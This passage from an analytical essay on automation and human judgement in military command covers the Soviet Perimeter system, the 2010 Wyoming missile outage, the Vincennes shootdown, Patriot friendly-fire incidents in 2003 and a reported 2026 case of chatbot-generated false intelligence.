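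The rule of waiting for detonations made both alarms less dangerous, but Russia's published doctrine no longer commits its leaders to waiting. The 2020 version lists "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. In 2024 the government extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other air and space weapons, without specifying that they must be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the procedure itself has changed little because the reasons for waiting are the same. If Russia began to rely on launch on warning, its leaders would have to judge an alarm like the one in 1983 without waiting to see whether any warheads exploded.

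## Automated launch control: the Soviet Perimeter system and the American missile outage of 2010

Soviet planners chose to wait for the first enemy warheads to explode before launching their own missiles. They had to expect some of those warheads to hit the leadership in Moscow, so they needed a way to send a launch order after the leaders had been killed. The preliminary command, which the leaders would issue while still alive, authorized that order. A system called Perimeter was one means of delivering the order.

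### An order sent by missile

A Soviet launch order normally passed down through several levels of command. An attack could break this chain at many points, because its headquarters, cables and radio masts were fixed in place. According to Podvig, Perimeter bypassed the intermediate levels with command missiles, which carried a transmitter instead of a warhead and sent the order directly to individual silos.

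Such a transmitter reaches farther the higher it is. At an altitude of 1,000 km, for example, it has a line of sight to points on the ground up to about 3,300 km away, so a few command missiles could cover the missile fields of a very large country.

The documented procedure has five steps:

1. The leaders issue the preliminary command. It authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, if certain conditions hold.
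2. The reserve post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded.
3. It establishes that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff have gone.
4. Somebody in the surviving chain of command assesses the situation and decides whether to retaliate.
5. The command missiles take off and transmit the order, and the surviving nuclear missiles fire.

Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had at the fourth step. They might have weighed the decision as the leaders would have, or followed an instruction that left them little choice.

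The designers of the Soviet command system worried about misuse. They studied how many people should take part in a decision, and they required an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig learned of this requirement in an interview in 2002. The requirement did not cover a launch that officers, following the rules, ordered because they had misunderstood what had happened.

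### The "Dead Hand"

Perimeter is better known as the Dead Hand, a name that writers have used for quite different arrangements. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviets built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an only semi-automated system that detects signs of a nuclear explosion and the loss of the military hierarchy, after which three officers deep in a bunker launch the command rockets.

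*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Perimeter as a system with a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detects an explosion, it checks its communications link to the leadership. If the link is dead, it transfers launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. In this account, a person still orders the launch.

According to Podvig, Perimeter's reserve post had no authority to order anything until the leaders had issued the preliminary command, which they would probably have done only if they thought an attack was under way or close. The Bulletin's short account and the fuller one by Schwartz and Horowitz both leave out this command, although Schwartz and Horowitz do mention that somebody must first turn the system on. The omission makes Perimeter seem always ready to start a war if its sensors and telephone lines failed at the same time.

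Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a proposal for a fully automatic mode, in which the reserve post would issue the launch order as soon as its conditions were met, perhaps without any person taking part. The leaders would have switched this mode on during a "threatening period" and told the adversary it was on. According to the same documents, the proposal did not win enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in this mode.

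This evidence is better than Blair's single sentence because it dates from the period and addresses the exact point in dispute. It is still thin, because documents about a decision cannot establish what the equipment could do, and Russian practice may have changed since. The Bulletin notes reports that the system is still in place.

Telling the adversary was important to the proposal because a threat deters only people who know about it. The Bulletin quotes the scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, who complains that a doomsday machine is pointless "if you keep it a secret". Yet the Soviet Union never tried to explain its nuclear command procedures to the United States, and Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed an explanation. American officials had reacted with considerable scepticism to the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

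The United States prepared differently for the loss of its leaders. Blair describes declassified documents in which successive presidents gave senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. He argues that Soviet leaders could not accept such an arrangement because their political culture kept control at the top. Perimeter had the same purpose, but a Soviet officer's authority depended on an order that the leaders would issue at the time.

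### Whether a guaranteed reply buys time

The best argument for a system like Perimeter is that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait and see whether a warning is true.

A small calculation shows how much this assurance can matter. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real and *s* the chance that retaliation will still be possible after waiting. Let *R* be the harm, in the leaders' eyes, of being unable to retaliate, and *W* the harm of starting a war by mistake. Firing at once looks better to them only if

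*p* × (1 − *s*) × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose that leaders dread a failure to retaliate and a mistaken war equally (*R* = *W*), and that the alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of a good warning system in a crisis. They would fire if they saw more than about a 10 per cent risk that waiting would leave them unable to retaliate. A backup that cut this risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would therefore lead them to wait instead of fire. These weights are invented, and leaders who thought a mistaken war ten times worse than a failure to retaliate would wait with or without the backup.

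The calculation depends on whether an order would get through, and an officer in a bunker can send it as well as a computer can. So the argument supports Perimeter as Podvig documents it, but gives little reason to remove the officer. The argument also holds if the system is kept secret, because only the side that owns it has to believe it would work.

The argument against such a system is that its conditions may prove less than they appear to. The requirements look like separate safeguards, each excluding a different mistake. The last column below is an inference from the design, and no source records a failure of this kind in Perimeter.

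| Condition | Mistake it guards against | How it might be met without a general attack |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary command | A launch that the leaders never authorised | The leaders issue it in a crisis or after a false alarm |
| Nuclear explosions | A false report from satellites or radars | One weapon explodes by accident, or one missile arrives |
| Loss of the leadership and General Staff | Officers acting while the leaders can still decide | A fault cuts the communications links |

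A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could meet the second and third conditions together, because it would shake the ground, release radiation, kill the leaders and destroy their telephone lines. Soviet leaders might have treated one explosion as an accident and held back, but the people most likely to show that restraint would be dead, and the decision would pass to a reserve post with less information. The preliminary command offers some protection, since the accident would have to happen while that command was in force. But an accident is also more likely in a crisis, when commanders move and ready many more weapons.

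The judgement that a "threatening period" has begun can also be wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, and its assessments contributed to the war scare of 1983. If a government used such a program to decide when to activate an automatic system, the same bias could affect the first condition and how people interpret the other two.

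In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own automated response based on artificial intelligence. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones had left too little time for a decision. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College attacked the idea, largely because removing people could lead to an accidental launch. The proposal addresses a real weakness, but submarines and command posts that are harder to destroy would also address it, without needing a machine to recognise a nuclear war. Engineers could not train such a machine on examples, because states with large nuclear arsenals have never gone to war with each other.

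### Threats to hand the decision to a computer

Another attraction of automation is that it might make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can reply in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel makes his threat not to swerve believable. Handing a launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because a computer would not take the consequences of retaliation into account unless somebody had programmed it to.

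Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read two versions of a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. In the first, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In the second, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some respondents learned that Putin would decide, while others learned that Russia's artificial intelligence would fire automatically if its early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

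The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, about 400 for each kind of threat. They read an explicit statement that the computer or Putin "would make the final decision". That statement may have exaggerated the contrast, and the second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left it out. In October 2024 the survey company YouGov put the second experiment's wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each member read both threats, in random order.

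| Effect of automation, compared with a threat under human control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

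In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated threat. Automation did not significantly increase people's general fear of Russia or their support for military spending, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was enough to push those answers close to their limits.

Members of Parliament were more willing to give way to an automated threat, although they thought it no more likely to be carried out than a non-automated one. They put the likelihood at about 39 per cent in both cases. The nine-point difference in willingness to give way amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, or that they expected backing down to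 be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

A survey also cannot reproduce the hardest part of such a threat, which is convincing others that the machine exists and is switched on. A government is unlikely to prove this by showing an enemy its source code. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed the machine's existence and status, which removed the doubt. In their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and accept that governments would have a reason to bluff.

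The survey's imagined Russian system is far more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter was meant for retaliation and required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The imagined system would fire on a report from the early-warning system alone, even if there had been no explosion and the president was alive and able to object. A false detection like the one in September 1983 would be enough to launch a nuclear weapon. Fear of such a mistake might make the threat more effective, since brinkmanship depends on raising the other side's estimate of the risk.

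Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO governments against building such systems. They propose a treaty banning automated launch, which would go further than existing pledges of human control, but concede that inspectors might be unable to verify compliance. They also recommend that nuclear states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would remove one of the main reasons for automating them.

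### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case its leaders lost contact with their missiles. In October 2010, American crews lost normal contact with 50 of their missiles, although there had been no attack.

Shortly before two in the morning on 23 October, a lieutenant telephoned from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming to report the loss. He told the support staff that the crews had "no idea what's happening right now", according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. The missiles were the 319th Missile Squadron's Minuteman IIIs, which made up one-ninth of the American land-based force.

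Five underground launch control centres ran the squadron, each normally responsible for ten missiles. Buried cables connect the centres and silos in a shared network. Borja (2020) explains in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* that a centre can communicate with all 50 missiles, so it can take over if another centre fails. When one centre sends commands, a second monitors them.

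The centres regularly send each missile an electronic query about its condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing an Air Force spokesman, reported that these queries got out of sync and jammed the network. Messages on a shared line can be read only if the senders take turns. If one transmits out of turn, it interferes with the others, so equipment that is working also appears to have stopped responding.

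The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one centre, and most of the others soon rejoined the network. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that normal communications returned once the crews had isolated the malfunctioning centre and shut it down.

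Early reports blamed a power failure, and Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeated that explanation, but the Air Force denied any outright loss of power or communications. The denial about communications is less contradictory than it sounds, because the cables still carried signals even though the crews could not use them.

Investigators reported the cause on 15 November. According to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, a replacement circuit card was one-eighth of an inch (about three millimetres) short of being fully seated in its slot, so a repair had introduced the fault. "This scenario sounded very familiar," the investigators wrote, because the same thing had happened in 1998 and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. One of these, which the investigators thought might have prevented the incident,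 was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them to check that they were level.

High-reliability theorists expect good organisations to learn from small failures. Here the Air Force had learned the lesson and written it down, but twelve years later the people replacing cards were not applying it.

### How much control remained

VICE News reported that the crews could not have stopped an unauthorised launch attempt while contact was lost. The Air Force said there was never any danger of one and that the missiles' wartime capability was unaffected. Both claims can be partly right. The network lets one centre see and check what another is doing, and the jam seems to have removed that safeguard for most of an hour. But Borja notes that launch crews do not hold all the codes they need to fire their missiles, so a rogue crew or an intruder would still have lacked them.

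Commanders could also still have launched the missiles on a genuine order. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an official Pentagon account, reports that backup systems were working and that commanders could have controlled the missiles from an aircraft. The aircraft mattered most because it did not depend on the jammed cables. Troops sent by the Air Force to inspect the silos found no damage or sign of sabotage, according to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010), a Voice of America report.

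A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that the outage was "not a significant disruption". John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, called it "a big deal". He had seen contact lost with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 alerts of 24 hours each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

His figures show why the event was so alarming at first. If he was watching ten missiles, each lost contact on about one day in 850. If such faults were independent, the chance of all 50 missiles dropping out on the same day would be less than 1 in 10^140. Anyone who assumed independence would have had to conclude that an enemy or a saboteur was responsible. SAC's officers reasoned this way in November 1961, when a single telephone switch cut their lines to Thule and NORAD at the same time.

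Because the five control centres shared a network, one badly fitted card disrupted all of them, but the crews could also hand all 50 missiles to a single centre while they looked for the fault. Separate networks would have confined the disruption to ten missiles, but no other centre could have taken over those ten.

### Silence as evidence

Perimeter's reserve command post was to treat lost communication with the leadership as part of the evidence that an attack had destroyed the leadership, whereas in Wyoming an equipment fault caused the loss of communication. This comparison is an inference, as no source connects the Wyoming outage with Perimeter.

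In the 2010 outage, American crews lost contact with missiles below them in the chain of command, whereas a Soviet reserve post would have lost contact with the leaders above it. The outage could not have set off a system built on the Soviet rules, because Perimeter also required nuclear explosions and there were none in Wyoming. But it shows that a sudden, complete loss of contact across many links can have a trivial cause. Perimeter's third condition therefore adds less certainty than its designers may have hoped, especially if one explosion has already damaged the communications.

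During the 45-minute outage in Wyoming, crews who knew their equipment and were not under attack needed longer than the flight of an ICBM to find out which part had failed. If a reserve post had faced the same outage and allowed only half an hour of silence before concluding that its leaders were dead, it would have been wrong. Such a post could wait for hours and try to reach them by aircraft, radio or messenger, provided that its command missiles were safe from attack in the meantime.

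## Three military cases outside the nuclear forces: 1988, 2003 and 2026

No one in the nuclear forces has fired because of a false alarm, so those episodes cannot show what happens when people do. Crews of conventional weapons have fired because of mistaken warnings. In 1988 an American warship destroyed an airliner, and in 2003 American missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In 2026, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

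### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles against them. Because Aegis recorded its own data and most of the buttons its operators pressed, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the machine's data with the crew's beliefs almost second by second.

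The US Navy was escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, commanders told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before defending themselves. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft shared with airliners. Intelligence officers also warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend.

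At 06:43 Greenwich time on 3 July, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. One of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the control room.

| Greenwich time | Airliner's distance (nautical miles) and recorded altitude | Aboard the Vincennes |
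|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a code used by Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
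| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Rogers's advisers begin to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had been focused on the gunboats for most of that time.

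### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

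The identification codes come from a transponder, a radio on the aircraft that answers a challenge. Mode II is military, but any aircraft can send Mode III. The identification supervisor had a separate instrument that challenged aircraft within a distance window he chose. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and set the window there. He had to move the window by hand, so it stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship.

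Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the challenge, and the supervisor took its reply for Flight 655's. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. The hidden interaction was between the airliner's moving symbol, the fixed window for receiving replies, and the weather, and it occurred without any part failing.

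The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the captain's advisers. The altitudes on the command circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. He then reported, eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which he was so sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14 that he unconsciously altered the data to fit. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he might have confused the altitude with the distance, which was falling.

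Three other crew members supported him, but perhaps not independently. One supervisor later recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The investigators matched this reading to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

The layout of the equipment made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show changes in its altitude. To track those, an officer had to read a number on his own console and remember the previous one. Rogers did not normally use his console readout and relied on the air-warfare officer beside him. That officer relied on the petty officer and did not check the readout directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he considered reliable.

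Aegis delayed the launch slightly. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence was new to the post and repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but the system did not assign one until his superior completed the authorisation. These controls could stop an unauthorised launch, but they did not require anyone to check the target's altitude.

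Rogers gave the investigators 16 reasons for judging the aircraft hostile, and many of them also fitted an airliner. It had left an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and the ship detected no radar signals from it. It was not answering warnings, but its pilots were busy with the climb and air traffic control, and were probably not listening to the emergency frequency. It was heading for the Vincennes partly because the cruiser had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre line during the gun battle. The reports of an F-14 code and a descent pointed much more clearly to an attack, but both were false.

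The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, received similar data. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, and he saw no electronic sign of an attack. Two of his crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrim flight and recalled telling a superior, who did not remember hearing this. The captain had an easier decision because his ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it. But his judgement shows that the information available at sea that morning did not have to lead an officer to conclude that the aircraft was attacking.

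Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably had not. He argued that without the F-14 report, the crew would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that they had to treat as hostile and that could have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits Rogers's conduct better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because he had no electronic evidence of an attack, which suggests that he was still weighing what he heard.

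The ship's formal report, sent almost ten hours after the engagement, repeated the mistaken account of an F-14 descending at 7,800 feet. In his first public statement, Crowe described an aircraft diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators could correct these errors only because they had the Aegis tapes.

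Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors and cleared Aegis. Crowe nevertheless recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, and nobody faced disciplinary action.

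### The reused track number

Another explanation is the way ships shared radar data over a network called Link 11, which gave every aircraft a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474. Within about a minute, the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis correctly combined the two tracks, keeping the number 4131 and dropping 4474.

At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and reused the track number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than a hundred miles to the south-east. Anyone on the Vincennes who then called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude.

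One operator did select 4474, for five seconds at 06:52, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two of the crew later recalled for Flight 655. The investigators concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred, since no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out an operator asking about 4474 by mistake.

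The reused number may explain the false speed, but there is little evidence connecting it with the false descent. The strike aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator selected it, far higher than the crew's figure for Flight 655. He looked at it at least 45 seconds before the altitude reports on the command circuit went wrong. The petty officer who reported the descent most insistently also remembered the change of number, so he is unlikely to have used the old one. However, the investigators could not recover what Rogers and the two officers beside him had selected on their consoles, so one of them may have called up 4474 as well.

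### Whether the crew rejected the machine

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of West Point cadets' trust in automated advice, uses the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected this output.

The official inquiry contradicts the first half of that claim. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" under a task-force rule that covered every aircraft from Iran. Crist later ordered that rule corrected.

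Aegis held accurate data, and the investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on that data alone. The clearest case of someone discounting the data came after the Mode II report, when the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again, received only a Mode III code, and still believed it was an F-14. This was partly excusable, because military aircraft can also send Mode III codes.

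But the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 had come from an instrument. The supervisor accepted a stray reading that happened to match the code of an Iranian fighter, which looks more like automation bias. The air-warfare officer trusted his colleagues, who were wrong, and never looked at the displayed altitude, so he could not have weighed it and rejected it.

Whether the crew's error is called distrust affects the choice of remedy. If the crew had distrusted Aegis, they would have needed more confidence in it, but more confidence would not have helped the supervisor recognise that his reading came from the wrong aircraft. He needed a window that followed the target, and the officers needed a display that made the climb obvious.

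### Patriot and its automatic mode

Unlike Aegis on the Vincennes, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classifies its targets as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, traces the system's automatic mode to nuclear defence. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a mistaken shot can kill the people the system is meant to protect.

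When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, although he had warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble.

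Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and an American F/A-18 in April. The two incidents killed three aircrew. Hawley had predicted these accidents, which is a reason for some caution about his explanation of them. But the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the defense secretary, independently found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

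Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Shooting down aircraft was not generally the batteries' job in that war, but the rules let them defend themselves against such missiles. Given the computer's mistake, the crew's decision to fire followed the rules. If they had waited and the object had been a missile, it might have destroyed their radar.

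Two checks that might have exposed the mistake were weak. One was Mode IV, a military identification signal that the Vincennes investigators had called the only transponder mode that could settle whether to fire. In 2003 it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The other check was tracks from radar aircraft and warships, which the communication links and software could not reliably combine with Patriot's own. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own headquarters was sometimes weak.

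### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could track and classify a target without shooting. This precaution contributed to the second accident, which Hawley reconstructs:

1. Electromagnetic interference with a radar produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
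2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as a launcher became ready.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position of the missile. It found no missile there, but it did find the F/A-18.

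Radars operating near one another can interfere with each other in this way. A radar's receiver is sensitive enough to pick up faint echoes of its own pulses. If another radar transmits nearby on a similar frequency, its signal may be much stronger than any real echo, and the software may mistake several such signals for the path of a moving object. Crews can reduce the risk by spacing the radars or their frequencies further apart, but a battery with no outside information is unlikely to recognise a false track.

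Because the batteries were in automatic mode, bringing a launcher from standby to ready was the last step before firing. The director's order to prepare therefore caused the system to fire, although he had not decided to destroy the target. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The crew that shot down the Tornado relied too heavily on the system's classification, but the F/A-18 was lost largely because the director misunderstood what the system would do next.

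An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because enough evidence was available to destroy the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and suspected the board was judging the evidence with hindsight. The crew had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board also described a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, and the pilot bombed a radar in response. By treating the aircraft as hostile, Patriot had given the pilot a reason to treat the battery as hostile too.

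### Why a rare error mattered

Patriot's record in 2003 shows that a system that seldom makes mistakes can still be dangerous to trust. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or casualties. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) were mistakes.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Even that low rate produced two mistakes alongside only nine correct engagements, because there were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for each Iraqi missile.

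The proportion of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes depended partly on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of the total. If Iraq had fired none, every engagement would have been a mistake. This calculation assumes the same number of errors, although a larger attack would probably have changed how crews used the system. It also counts only shots, and Patriot may have misclassified other aircraft without firing. But it shows why an instruction to trust the machine made more sense for Safeguard, designed for a large nuclear attack, than for Patriot in Iraq.

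After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No further Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but he doubts that adding human approval achieves much by itself. People are bad at watching for rare events. A general described the work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of paying little attention, an operator must work out what is happening and overrule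 the computer within that minute. If the operator lacks the skill to do this, Hawley argues, the system is in practice fully automatic even with a person at the controls.

He recommends giving operators long experience with difficult cases, so that they learn when to trust Patriot's classifications. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because a crew that insisted on checking each missile would be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. By 2017 the Army had begun teaching crews to question the classifications, but it had not substantially lengthened their training. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

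### A chatbot's finding in a standard report

Patriot's crews knew that a computer had classified the target, but in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, officers acted on a machine's mistake that did not look like a machine's output. An intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

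According to CNN, an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and forces prepared to board the ship. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to it. These events are therefore much less well established than those of the Vincennes case, which investigators could check against recordings.

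If the account is right, the format mattered as much as the original error. A standard report looks the same whether its central claim comes from a cargo document, an informant or a chatbot, and its readers normally assume that an analyst has examined the evidence. The second use of AI added no evidence, but it removed signs that might have led a reader to ask for it. As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of such reports are correct, but only 20 per cent of unchecked chatbot findings of this kind are. An officer who sees only the finished report would reasonably put the chance that it is correct at 90 per cent, when 20 per cent would be nearer the truth.

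NORAD's filler messages in 1980 also had the format of real reports, but officers noticed that the numbers made no sense. A chatbot's mistake can be harder to spot because, as Kahn and colleagues observe, current AI systems often make plausible but false statements instead of failing obviously. The story of a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components towards a war zone was coherent, and officers at war with Iran had reason to take it seriously.

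Agreement among the report's readers could not confirm the claim about the cargo, just as matching screens had not confirmed the warning in November 1979. To test the claim, someone had to check the material the chatbot had used or find evidence about the cargo from another source.

The analyst's behaviour looks like automation bias, but the term fits the officers less well. If they did not know that the finding came from a chatbot, they were trusting the analyst and the procedures behind the report. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have helped only if they could see from the report that AI was involved. A label on each machine-generated claim would show them when to apply that scepticism. They would also need a link to the underlying evidence, because the label alone could lead them to dismiss accurate findings.

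The operation stopped before American forces boarded the ship. Commanders have more time to doubt their information before boarding a ship than when an aircraft is approaching. A ship at 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles in a day, so they can often watch it for hours while somebody checks the intelligence. Rogers had less than four minutes, and the Patriot director had no chance to reconsider between his order and the launch.

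The immediate danger in 2026 was a confrontation at sea. A mistaken boarding would have put armed Americans aboard another nuclear power's ship because of a false accusation about nuclear weapons. The two governments could still have ended the incident by talking if nobody had fired yet.

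## Experiments on trust in automated advice

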